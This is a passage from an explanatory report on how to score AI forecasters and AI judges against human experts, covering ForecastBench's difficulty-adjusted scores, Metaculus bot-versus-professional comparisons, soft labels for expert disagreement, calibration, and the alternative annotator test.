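where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong from weak. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a right answer. One unit of extra ability raises that chance to 88% if a is 2, but only to 62% if a is 0.5. Questions with low discrimination say little about who is better, so Prophet Arena gives them less weight. Such weights can change a ranking even when everyone answers the same questions, which subtraction can't do.

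An evaluator who suspects that some questions are too noisy to be informative can check directly whether good forecasters do better on them. Dividing by expert disagreement tries to achieve the same thing less directly, by inferring noise from the experts' spread. However, the direct check takes a lot of data. The slides for *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* describe item response models for a forecasting test and report reasonably stable estimates a month apart, but for that comparison the researchers fixed discrimination at 1 for every question because estimating it reliably takes a larger sample.

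The Forecasting Research Institute compared several of these scores in simulations, where the true skill of each forecaster is known. Dominus gives the results as rank correlations between the estimated and the true order, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier score relative to a reference forecast | 0.78 |
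| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

All three scores that use some kind of comparison did much better than the plain Brier score. This is good evidence for adjusting when question sets differ, but weaker evidence that 0.91 is the right figure for ForecastBench, since simulated forecasters behave as their designers assume. The institute did try to make the test hard, for example by drawing questions on which the market's errors poorly predicted what forecasters found difficult.

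### AI systems against superforecasters

ForecastBench's best-known result depends on this adjustment. In October 2025, the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score was 0.081 and the best model's was 0.101. Extrapolating the trend, the institute expected the scores to meet in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, it declared that they had likely reached parity.

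The Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement rests on tests of whether each system is as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for a system from the start-up Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that, if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 14% of the time. That result doesn't rule out equal accuracy, but it doesn't establish it either. The superforecasters' score also relies partly on a small sample. By Dominus's count, only 57 of their market questions had been resolved by August, and these made up half of their overall score.

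Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers these the better test of human-like judgement, since dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates. It cautioned that the confidence intervals for the overall result overlapped substantially and fitted parity better than an AI lead, that the overall ranking could shift as more questions resolved, and that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time.

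Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*, published later in July, that the human side of the comparison is a snapshot from July 2024, when individuals worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and the company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. It had already argued in April, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the participants faced many questions under severe time pressure. On average about eight of them answered each question, while even a basic client order gets at least 16. The company also suspects that AI developers have had time to tune their systems to the dataset questions, whose format and sources are now public.

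Much of this argument is right, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in it. A difficulty adjustment can correct for which questions people answered, but not for the conditions in which they answered them. The result is therefore parity with what these superforecasters did in 2024, and a well-organised team might have done better. The argument is weaker as a defence of human forecasters in general, because most people who need a forecast don't have 16 superforecasters with time to discuss it.

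The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), posted on 19 November after conversations with people at the institute, still linked to the July announcement as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans.

The tournaments on Metaculus avoid the problem by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, Metaculus had a team of ten professional forecasters answer 99 of the questions in its bot tournament, and hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then compared the median forecast of the professionals with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions. The head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two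 teams gave to the actual outcome, at least for yes-or-no questions. The summer report by Wilson gives the bot team's average for six tournaments, with negative numbers where the professionals did better:

| Tournament | Bot team's head-to-head score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
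| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means that the professionals assigned about 22% more probability to the actual outcome. By summer 2026 that advantage had almost disappeared, and the p-value for the remaining gap was 0.935. That result implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with a lead of around 6 points for either side.

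This result is the more convincing of the two because it doesn't depend on a difficulty adjustment. Like ForecastBench, it shows the best AI systems and strong human forecasters now very close. Individually, the professionals still had an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine of the ten in the spring. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in the open Metaculus Cup, where people and bots also compete on the same questions. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such agents.

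An adjustment can also decide a close comparison if only one side receives it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published comparisons, discusses a test on 177 questions in which a language model had a Brier score of 0.0999 and the human crowd had 0.0952. Statistical recalibration improved the model's score to 0.0934, which put it ahead, but the crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated. The proof about rankings applies only when the evaluator treats every forecaster the same way, so it doesn't cover this case.

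### What an adjusted score can hide

Participants in ForecastBench's tournament can see market prices, and some models just repeat them. In the October 2025 results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompt. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. GPT-4.5 was also the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones, so copying evidently worked well.

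Subtracting difficulty would make copying easy to spot if the institute published the adjusted scores directly. A forecaster who submits the market's price on the day the forecast is due gets an adjusted score of exactly zero. But the leaderboard shows a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Before applying the formula to market questions, the institute adds the average difficulty of the whole question pool back to the adjusted score. A copier therefore gets an index in the low seventies, which looks respectable, and nothing on the leaderboard marks it as copied.

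Dominus calculated that a model copying the prices in its prompts would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. That score reflects the fact that those prices are ten days older than the ones in the difficulty calculation and slightly less accurate. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored 70.9 or lower.

The institute's own baseline models forecast better when they see the market price. The institute runs them twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Without the price, they were barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, and even with it, they did worse than if they had simply copied it. Someone who only wants good probabilities may not mind a model that copies the price, because copying is accurate, but it fails on questions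 that no market covers.

Dominus also tested 527 entries separately and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market, while none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison is demanding because it uses the newer price, which the prompts didn't contain. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with adjusted scores of −0.022 and −0.017, both of which would be significant in a single test. Other people had already singled out these two, so judging them without the correction is reasonable. Their forecasts probably do add some information to the market's.

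Most language models seem to add very little information beyond the market price. Vaticinus Research took a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone, added a forecaster's prediction, and measured how much the fit improved. On 25 ForecastBench rounds between 2024 and 2026, leading language models improved it by about 0.001 nats of log-likelihood per question, which corresponds to giving 0.1% more probability to what happened. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09 nats, or 9% more probability. The language models' figure didn't rise over the two years, even though their Brier scores improved.

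The human figure comes from one round with 56 market questions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The test also mainly covered models that ForecastBench runs with simple prompts. Specialised systems with research tools did slightly better, although the group calls that signal fragile. Murphy's results are similar. He compared four agents with a baseline that used only market prices and historical base rates, with no language model. Only his own agent beat the baseline significantly overall, and none of the four did so on market questions alone.

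Adding the average difficulty back also makes published scores move when no forecast has changed. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though they had made all their forecasts on a single day in July 2024 and their adjusted score was the same on both dates. The index fell because the pool of resolved questions had become harder for the market, whose average Brier score had risen by 37%. Anyone who compared the superforecasters' 80.3 from April with the 76.6 that Cassi AI's system had in August would have thought the humans were still well ahead, when they had just fallen behind in the August scores.

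The square root in the Brier Index causes a smaller problem. The institute first called the index a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but two readers pointed out that it isn't. Kučinskas and colleagues conceded the error in March 2026. For a single question, the index is 100 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, in percentage points. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 if they report 70%, and an index of 70 if they report 100%.

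The incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of questions grows, and with ten independent questions the best report is very close to the honest one. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions. It also averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the index ranks the models exactly as the Brier score does. But the change of scale moved the projected date of parity from March to May 2027, because a straight line through the old scores becomes a curve in the new ones.

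A more serious problem is that subtracting the market's Brier score assumes a question that is hard for the market raises everyone's score by the same amount. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question is higher by 0.20, the average forecaster's is higher by only about 0.135. The adjustment subtracts the full 0.20, so the average forecaster's adjusted score improves by about 0.065 merely because the question is harder. The same effect gave A its doubtful lead when it skipped item 1. Forecasters have much more room to improve on a market price near 50% than on one close to 0 or 100%, where the possible improvement is small and any departure from the price is likely to worsen their scores.

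The average forecaster therefore does best, relative to the market, where the market is least certain. The adjusted score differs by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. An entrant with unusually uncertain questions could therefore rank higher without forecasting any better. This barely affects the comparison with superforecasters, because strong forecasters show a smaller difference of 0.013, and the superforecasters' mix of questions was close enough to the general one that correcting for it changes their score by only 0.0006. The mix might matter more in a benchmark that let people pick their own questions, which could guard against this by also reporting results by the market's level of certainty.

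The two-way model has its own weakness on dataset questions, because it can't detect a new mistake that every model makes. If the mistake raises every model's Brier score on some questions by 0.1, the question effects rise by 0.1 and the forecaster effects don't change. The questions then appear to have become harder, and the leaderboard doesn't show that the models have become worse. Human answers to the same questions would expose the mistake, but the superforecasters have answered none since 2024. Until they do, researchers can look for such a failure in the raw Brier scores, but it would be hard to distinguish from a run of unpredictable events.

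## The case for making the spread of expert answers the target

Dividing by disagreement and subtracting difficulty both assume that each question has one right answer. Many researchers who work with human labels reject that assumption. If 60 of 100 qualified people call a comment offensive and 40 don't, these researchers treat the 60/40 split as the right answer and score a model on how well it predicts that split. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this work, describes a family of models that treat disagreement as systematic variation between annotators rather than as noise around a hidden true label. Li, Li and colleagues (*Judging with Confidence*, 2025) argue that an AI that rates other systems' outputs has to model the full distribution of preferences in a target population.

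On this view, dividing an error by expert disagreement makes no sense, because the disagreement is part of what the model has to predict. A model that misses it has made an error, and division would shrink that error on the items where experts differ most, which is where a confident answer misleads people most.

### Two models and a 60/40 split

Suppose the experts split 60/40 between labels X and Y. Model C gives X a probability of 100%, and model D gives X 55% and Y 45%. Both favour X, so accuracy against the majority label counts both as correct. The squared distance from the soft label tells them apart:

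- Model C: (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32
- Model D: (0.55 − 0.6)² + (0.45 − 0.4)² = 0.005

This is a Brier score with the experts' split in place of the outcome, summed over both labels. It shows C's overconfidence, which accuracy does not detect at all. But it doesn't reward hedging in every case. If all the experts had chosen X, C would score a perfect 0 and D would score 0.405.

A model that answered 45/55 would get the majority label wrong and still score 0.045, about a seventh of C's penalty. This scoring is reasonable if people want to know how contested a question is, but not if they only want to know what most experts would say.

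The split among the experts who answered is also only an estimate of the split among all experts. If the true split is 60/40, a model that predicts it exactly still has an expected squared distance of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / m from the split among m experts. That is 0.096 with five experts and 0.0048 with 100. So even with 100 experts, a single item isn't enough to reliably distinguish D from a perfect model. The noise adds the same amount to every model's expected squared distance, so it doesn't favour any model when results are averaged over many items, but it makes them all look worse on benchmarks with few experts per item.

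### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Squared distance is one of several measures in use. In the definitions below, pₖ is the share of experts who chose label k, and qₖ is the probability the model assigned to that label.

- Cross-entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ qₖ. Its lowest possible value is the entropy of the experts' answers, which a model reaches only by matching their split. The excess over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
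- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with the midpoint between them and averages the two KL divergences. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.
- Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between pₖ and qₖ. It gives the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- Soft accuracy is Σ min(pₖ, qₖ), the overlap between the distributions. For a single item it equals one minus the total variation distance.

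| Measure | Model C (100/0) | Model D (55/45) | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | infinite | 0.978 | 0.971 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.236 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Soft accuracy | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 |

All five give D the best score, but they differ in severity. Cross-entropy gives C an infinite penalty because C assigned zero probability to Y, a label that some experts chose. The penalty would still be infinite if only one expert in 100 had chosen Y, perhaps by a careless click.

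Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, borrowed soft accuracy from the analysis of satellite images, where one patch of land can be part water and part forest. They also define a soft F1 score for tasks in which an item can have several labels at once:

soft F1 = 2 Σ min(P, Q) / Σ (P + Q)

Here P is the share of experts who chose a label for an item, Q is the model's estimate of that share, and the sums run over all items and labels. Suppose 80% of lawyers say a client's problem concerns housing and 40% say it concerns a dispute with neighbours, while a model predicts 60% and 50%. The overlap is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and all four shares add up to 2.3, so the soft F1 is 2 × 1.0 / 2.3, or 0.87.

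Soft accuracy provably never exceeds one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and it can be much lower. If experts split evenly between two answers and a model assigns 20% to one and 80% to the other, its soft accuracy is 0.70, but one minus the divergence is 0.93, which looks nearly perfect.

Soft accuracy can reward overconfidence when few experts label each item. Suppose the true split is 60/40 but only one randomly chosen expert labels each item. Model C's expected soft accuracy is then 0.60, while a model that gives the true split can expect only 0.52. Squared distance, where lower is better, correctly favors the true split, with an expected value of 0.48 compared with 0.80 for C. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) calls total variation distance a proper scoring rule, but this holds only if the evaluator knows the true split or has enough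 votes to estimate it well.

The measures in the table also ignore the order of the labels. If every expert rates a comment 0 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a model that answers 1 scores as badly as one that answers 4. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, therefore train some of their models with the earth mover's distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move by the distance it moves. By this measure, the error from answering 4 is four times as large as the error from answering 1.

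Kurniawan and colleagues tested which metrics match expert judgement. Their data came from an Australian charity that gives free legal help, and an average of 5.5 practising lawyers had assigned each text to areas of law. The researchers trained two language models, the small RoBERTa and the larger LLaMA, in 13 different ways. They then showed 18 lawyers pairs of predictions and asked which was more accurate. About 1,200 of these judgements gave a ranking of the training methods, which they compared with each metric:

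| Metric | Correlation with lawyers, RoBERTa | Correlation with lawyers, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Soft F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary F1 (majority labels) | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| One minus Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Entropy correlation measures whether a model is uncertain on the same items as the experts. It did worst for RoBERTa, probably because it doesn't reflect which label the model or the experts favour. A model that gives two labels 40% and 60% has the same entropy as experts who split 60/40 between them.

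Kurniawan and colleagues recommend soft F1 and the divergence score, but the evidence for preferring them to ordinary F1 is thin. Ordinary F1 did almost as well for RoBERTa, and none of the correlations for LLaMA was statistically significant. They also used only one dataset.

The evidence that soft labels are useful in training is stronger. Across six datasets, training on soft labels beat training on majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Most of the exceptions were on metrics based only on the majority label.

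### Calibration when experts disagree

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Baan and colleagues show that calibration error is misleading when experts disagree and "correct" means "matches the majority label". If experts split 60/40 on every item, a model that reproduces the split exactly has 60% confidence in the majority label. It is scored as correct every time, so its calibration error is 40 percentage points. To look well calibrated, it would have to report 100% confidence, which would misrepresent what the experts think.

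Baan and colleagues confirmed this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its builders had chosen sentence pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed. The team compared RoBERTa with a hypothetical model that always matches the exact split of human answers. They also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident.

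| Model | Calibration error against majority labels | Mean distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Exact copy of the human split | 0.25 | 0.00 |

An exact copy of the human split looks worst on the usual calibration measure. By that measure, temperature scaling seems to remove most of RoBERTa's error, but it barely brings the model closer to the human split. It makes very large misses rarer, but RoBERTa also gets fewer items almost exactly right.

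To see what a realistic good result would look like, the researchers built two predictors, each from a random sample of 20 of the 100 votes on each item. The two had almost identical patterns of error, while RoBERTa's was very different, even after temperature scaling. RoBERTa's distance from the human split was therefore far larger than sampling noise would produce.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that calibrating a model against majority labels can make it less well calibrated to the full spread of annotators' answers. They built an artificial dataset with three groups of points. The correct label was certain in two groups, while in the third, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. Temperature scaling against majority labels reduced the calibration error on those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against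 labels drawn at random from the annotators' distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The scaling made the model more confident, since the majority label on the contested points was always the same, and most of the remaining error was on those points.

The remedy is to fit the correction to the distribution of annotators' answers instead. On four datasets, the best overall method of this kind reduced the error by 55–87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. For RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, the error fell from 10.6% to 2.6%. A more flexible correction fitted to majority labels did slightly worse than simple temperature scaling, so the problem was the target rather than the method. Two of the four datasets contain skin images with artificial annotations generated from typical rates of confusion between diagnoses. On the two datasets with real annotations, the reduction was 71–84%.

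One randomly chosen annotation per item was enough to fit the temperature almost as well as the full distribution of expert answers, because cross-entropy against single random labels averages out to cross-entropy against the full distribution. The method therefore needs far fewer annotations, but one per item can only correct a model's confidence in general. It can't show whether experts disagree about a particular scan.

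The correction also changes what the model's confidence means. A corrected confidence of 70% means that a randomly chosen annotator would agree with the model 70% of the time. When the question is whether a comment is offensive, there may be nothing more to know than how many annotators would agree. But a patient who reads "70% melanoma" will probably take it as the chance of having melanoma, which is a different quantity.

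### How well models predict disagreement

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested language models of five sizes on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot replies. They made 50 matched comparisons between reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, and ordinary chat models built on the same base.

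On items where annotators disagreed strongly, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the ordinary models in only 18% of the comparisons. On randomly chosen items the results were mixed. Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve the reasoning models' predictions, but step-by-step reasoning before answering usually made the ordinary models more accurate. The researchers read 40 items on which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's output took account of people's different backgrounds.

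The models' errors were large in absolute terms. On the strongly contested items, between a third and a half of the annotators chose the minority label, so a model that always answered 50% would miss the true share by at most 17 percentage points. Without examples in the prompt, the ordinary models missed by 19–24 points on average when they reasoned step by step, and the reasoning models by 22–26. This comparison is a little unfair, because the models weren't told that the researchers had picked contested items, but it shows that they often predicted agreement on items that divided the annotators.

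Small models trained on thousands of human labels came closer than the best large model on four of the five sets of contested items. On chatbot preferences, one of them missed by 9 points, against 18 for the best large model. That lead probably overstates the small model's ability, because its predicted disagreement barely correlated with the real disagreement on randomly chosen preference items. It may have answered close to 50% every time. On hate speech, the better of the two small models reached a correlation of 0.55, against 0.46 for the best large model.

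The way a model is prompted also matters. The researchers asked a model what share of annotators would choose a label, and compared this with asking it to label the item ten times and counting the results. On contested items, the direct estimate was closer to the real split in 98% of comparisons. An evaluator who measures a model's uncertainty by sampling repeated answers may therefore underestimate how well the model can predict disagreement.

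Ni and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and other open models available by mid-2025, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more consistently than predictions of the split on contested items, so newer models may not have closed the gap just by becoming more capable.

Zhang and Çöltekin trained small models to predict disagreement from the text alone, using graded ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was between about 0.3 and 0.45. They also tried to predict polarisation, which they measure as

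2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

where the three shares are those of annotators who chose the low, high and middle ratings. The index is 1 if half the annotators choose each extreme, and 0 if nobody chooses one of the extremes. For items with a true index close to 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. Such items were rare in training, and many items had only about five annotators, so some of the apparent polarisation was chance. Some of it also depends on who the annotators are, which no model can learn from the text.

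*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) warns that AI judges, which grade other systems' outputs, can also agree closely with the average human rating and still miss how much people disagree. It proposes correcting a judge's internal activations without retraining it, whereas *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training the judge to minimise the KL divergence from human ratings. Both methods assume that the human ratings are a good target.

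### When 40% of the experts are wrong

That reliance is the main weakness of soft labels. Suppose X and Y are diagnoses, the patient has X, and 40% of the experts mistakenly choose Y. Model C, which was certain of X, has a squared distance of 0 from the true diagnosis, and model D has 0.405. Against the soft label, C has 0.32 and D has 0.005, so D scores better because its answer reflects the experts' mistake. If the patient has Y and the experts' answers are the same, a model that is certain of Y scores 0.72 against the soft label, which is worse than the 0.32 for a model that is wrongly certain of X.

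A 60/40 split among experts also doesn't mean that X has a 60% chance of being true. Suppose X and Y are equally likely beforehand, and 100 experts each independently have a 60% chance of being right. A split of 60 to 40 then favours X by 1.5²⁰ to 1, or more than 3,000 to 1, so the sensible confidence in X is almost 100%, which is what C reported. With only five experts and a split of three to two, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the sensible confidence is 60%. Real experts often share training and evidence, so their errors are not independent and 3,000 to 1 is far too high, but the share of votes still isn't the same as the chance of being right.

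Numerical answers have the same problem. On item 3 of the earlier example, nearly all the experts answered close to 30, but the truth was 50. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would have an earth mover's distance of zero, while a model that answered 50 would have a distance of 20 points.

Defenders of soft labels reply that evaluators should first separate slips from stable differences of opinion, and use only the differences as the target. Baan and colleagues call this an important challenge for their own approach. Ni and colleagues selected contested items with a simple filter that required at least two annotators to have dissented from the majority. If five annotators agree but each slips 10% of the time, at least one dissents on 41% of items and at least two on only 8%. The filter would help little if experts slipped 40% of the time.

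Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate the causes more carefully. They start from the answers that each rater would consider acceptable after careful thought, which may be more than one. Slips then distort these sets, and finally the instructions force the rater to choose a single answer. In their notation,

O = F(Eθ)

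where θ is the distribution of the raters' considered opinions, E describes the slips, F describes how raters choose when they find several answers acceptable, and O is the split that the evaluator sees. Very different opinions can produce the same O. Here are three ways to get a 60/40 split:

| Cause of the split | Raters who would accept X on reflection | Raters who would accept Y on reflection | Raters who would repeat their answer |
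|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accept only X and 40% accept only Y | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Everyone accepts both and picks X 60% of the time | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Everyone accepts only X but slips 40% of the time | 100% | 0% | 52% |

The last column assumes that raters have forgotten their earlier answer and that their choices and slips are independent each time. The soft label is a good target only in the first row. In the second row, nobody would object to a model that always answers X or always answers Y, and in the third, the model should always answer X. Asking the same people again distinguishes the first row from the other two, and asking them to mark every acceptable answer distinguishes the second from the third.

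Whether raters must pick one answer or can mark several affects which AI judge an evaluator chooses. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced single answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen when raters could mark several. Although 31% is the worst case, collecting the extra answers is simple enough that most evaluators of subjective tasks should probably do it. Correcting for slips is harder because the evaluator has to estimate how often they occur. Guerdan and colleagues assume that every rater slips equally often on a given item, which is unlikely if some raters are careless.

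How much of the disagreement remains after this separation depends on the task. The annotators in Chew and colleagues' study mostly stood by their unusual readings of sentence pairs, so the spread of those readings is a reasonable target. The pathologists repeated only 53% of their own diagnoses of borderline biopsies, which makes them a much worse source of soft labels.

The reply works well for language and taste but only partly answers the objection in medicine and forecasting, where a stable difference of opinion can come from an expert's error. A radiologist who has learned to misread a certain shadow will misread it again next week and defend the reading when asked.

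Where a true answer exists, an evaluator can ask the model for both the probability of a diagnosis and the share of experts who would make it. The evaluator can check the probability against later tests or the patient's outcome, and the share against the experts' votes. Ni and colleagues argue that calibration and predicting disagreement are separate abilities, so a model may be good at one and poor at the other. A doctor learns more from reading that pneumonia is 95% likely and that 40% of radiologists would miss it than from either number alone.

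## The case for using a human annotator as the yardstick

Someone who needs scans labeled or essays graded often has to choose between a model and another person. To make that choice, it may be enough to know whether the model differs from the experts more than they differ from one another. If it doesn't, replacing an expert with the model should do little harm, even if the model often misses the majority label.

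Judging a model's accuracy requires knowing how well human experts do on the same items. A model that matches the majority label on 70% of items is doing poorly if a typical expert matches it on 95%, but well if a typical expert matches it on only 65%. Researchers can also make this comparison without knowing the true answers, so they can use it where expert labels are the only reference.

### The alternative annotator test

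Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a yes-or-no test. They recommend at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, measure how well the model agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well the left-out annotator does. For labels, the measure is the share of the others who gave the same answer. For numbers, it is the root mean squared distance from their answers.
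2. Calculate ρ_f, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the left-out annotator, and ρ_h, the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f > ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
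4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at or below 5%, even though the tests depend on one another.
5. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

A model can "win" against an annotator even if it does worse than the annotator more often than it does better. Suppose it does better on 15 of 100 items, does worse on 25 and ties on 60. Ties count for both sides, so ρ_f is 0.75 and ρ_h is 0.85. The gap of 0.10 is within an allowance of 0.2, but the p-value is about 0.06, so the model doesn't win. With the same shares on 200 items, the p-value falls to about 0.01 and the model wins. If the comparisons with the other annotators had the same result, the model would pass.

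The example with models A and B shows what the test ignores. Suppose two experts gave these answers, which fit the means and standard deviations used so far:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Model A | Model B | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 52 | 51 |
| Item 2 | 20 | 60 | 65 | 90 | 60 |
| Item 3 | 28 | 32 | 44 | 47 | 50 |

On item 2, leaving out expert 1 makes expert 2's answer of 60 the reference. Expert 1 is 40 points away from it, A is 5 away and B is 30 away, so both models beat expert 1. If expert 2 is left out instead, both models lose. A and B therefore get the same result on this item, although A missed the truth by 5 points and B by 30. On item 3, both models lose to both experts, although the models came much closer to the truth than the experts did.

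Calderon and colleagues compare models by their average advantage probability, which is ρ_f averaged over the annotators. It is 0.33 for A and 0.50 for B. They also prove that a model gets a perfect 1 if it always gives the majority label, or the mean answer for numerical questions. On item 3, such a model would answer 30.

They tried the test on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, climate articles and images of skin lesions, with six models of GPT-4o's generation. At least one model passed on eight datasets without any worked examples in the prompt. With four examples, two models also passed on a ninth dataset, made up of summary ratings.

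Passing depended little on raw accuracy. GPT-4o passed when it classified word associations into 16 types, even though it matched the majority label only 38% of the time, but failed when it compared chatbot conversations, where it matched the majority 68% of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed on 33% of the word associations, compared with 66% of the conversations. The conversation task also had only 120 items, which makes it harder to pass.

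Testing each aspect of a task separately revealed failures that the overall result did not show. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators on the skin lesion data as a whole, but on individual features, the models did well with color and struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

A model can apparently also pass such a test by giving summaries top marks while missing the few faulty ones, which users most need to find. When people rated whether a summary was consistent with its source, they gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral was the only model that gave it nearly as often, and its average advantage probability was 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the others. Yet across all four aspects of the summaries, its ratings correlated at only 0.12 with the human ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight when the labels are this unbalanced.

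The result also depends heavily on the choice of ε. In a test of four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. As with a fixed tolerance, evaluators should choose ε before they see the results.

Researchers have since used the test to decide whether models can grade students. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied it to answers in economics and medicine, and at least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of 103 grading criteria. But the paper tried about 56 combinations per criterion, and only 42% of them passed. Luck has a large effect on which of 56 combinations does best on the same data, so 90 is probably too optimistic for anyone who must choose a combination in advance.

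*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) sets a different standard by testing whether agreement within a group of annotators stays statistically equivalent when a model replaces one of them. The test showed equivalence for film ratings (p = 0.004) but not for judgements of political claims (p = 0.155). A model that agrees with people better than they agree with one another can fail this test. That makes sense if the aim is to preserve the variety of opinion, but not if it is to get the best labels.

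### Removing the raters' noise

Comparing a model with a human leaves the raters' noise in the data and makes allowance for it. Researchers in educational testing have instead tried to estimate the noise and remove it from the score. They assume that a human score H is the sum of a true score T, which is the average that infinitely many raters would give, and a random error E. If M is the machine's score, the proportional reduction in mean squared error is

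PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / Var(T)

A perfect system scores 1, and one that does no better than giving every essay the average true score gets 0. Nobody can observe T, but two ratings of the same essays are enough to estimate both quantities in the formula. Half the mean squared difference between the ratings gives the variance of the raters' error. Subtracting that from the variance of single human scores leaves Var(T), and subtracting it from the machine's mean squared distance from those scores leaves E[(M − T)²].

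Suppose human scores have a variance of 1.0 and the raters' error has a variance of 0.4. If the machine's mean squared distance from a single rater is 0.52, the usual R² is 1 − 0.52/1.0 = 0.48, which looks mediocre. Subtracting the raters' 0.4 from both figures gives a PRMSE of 1 − 0.12/0.6 = 0.80, because most of the machine's apparent error came from the raters.

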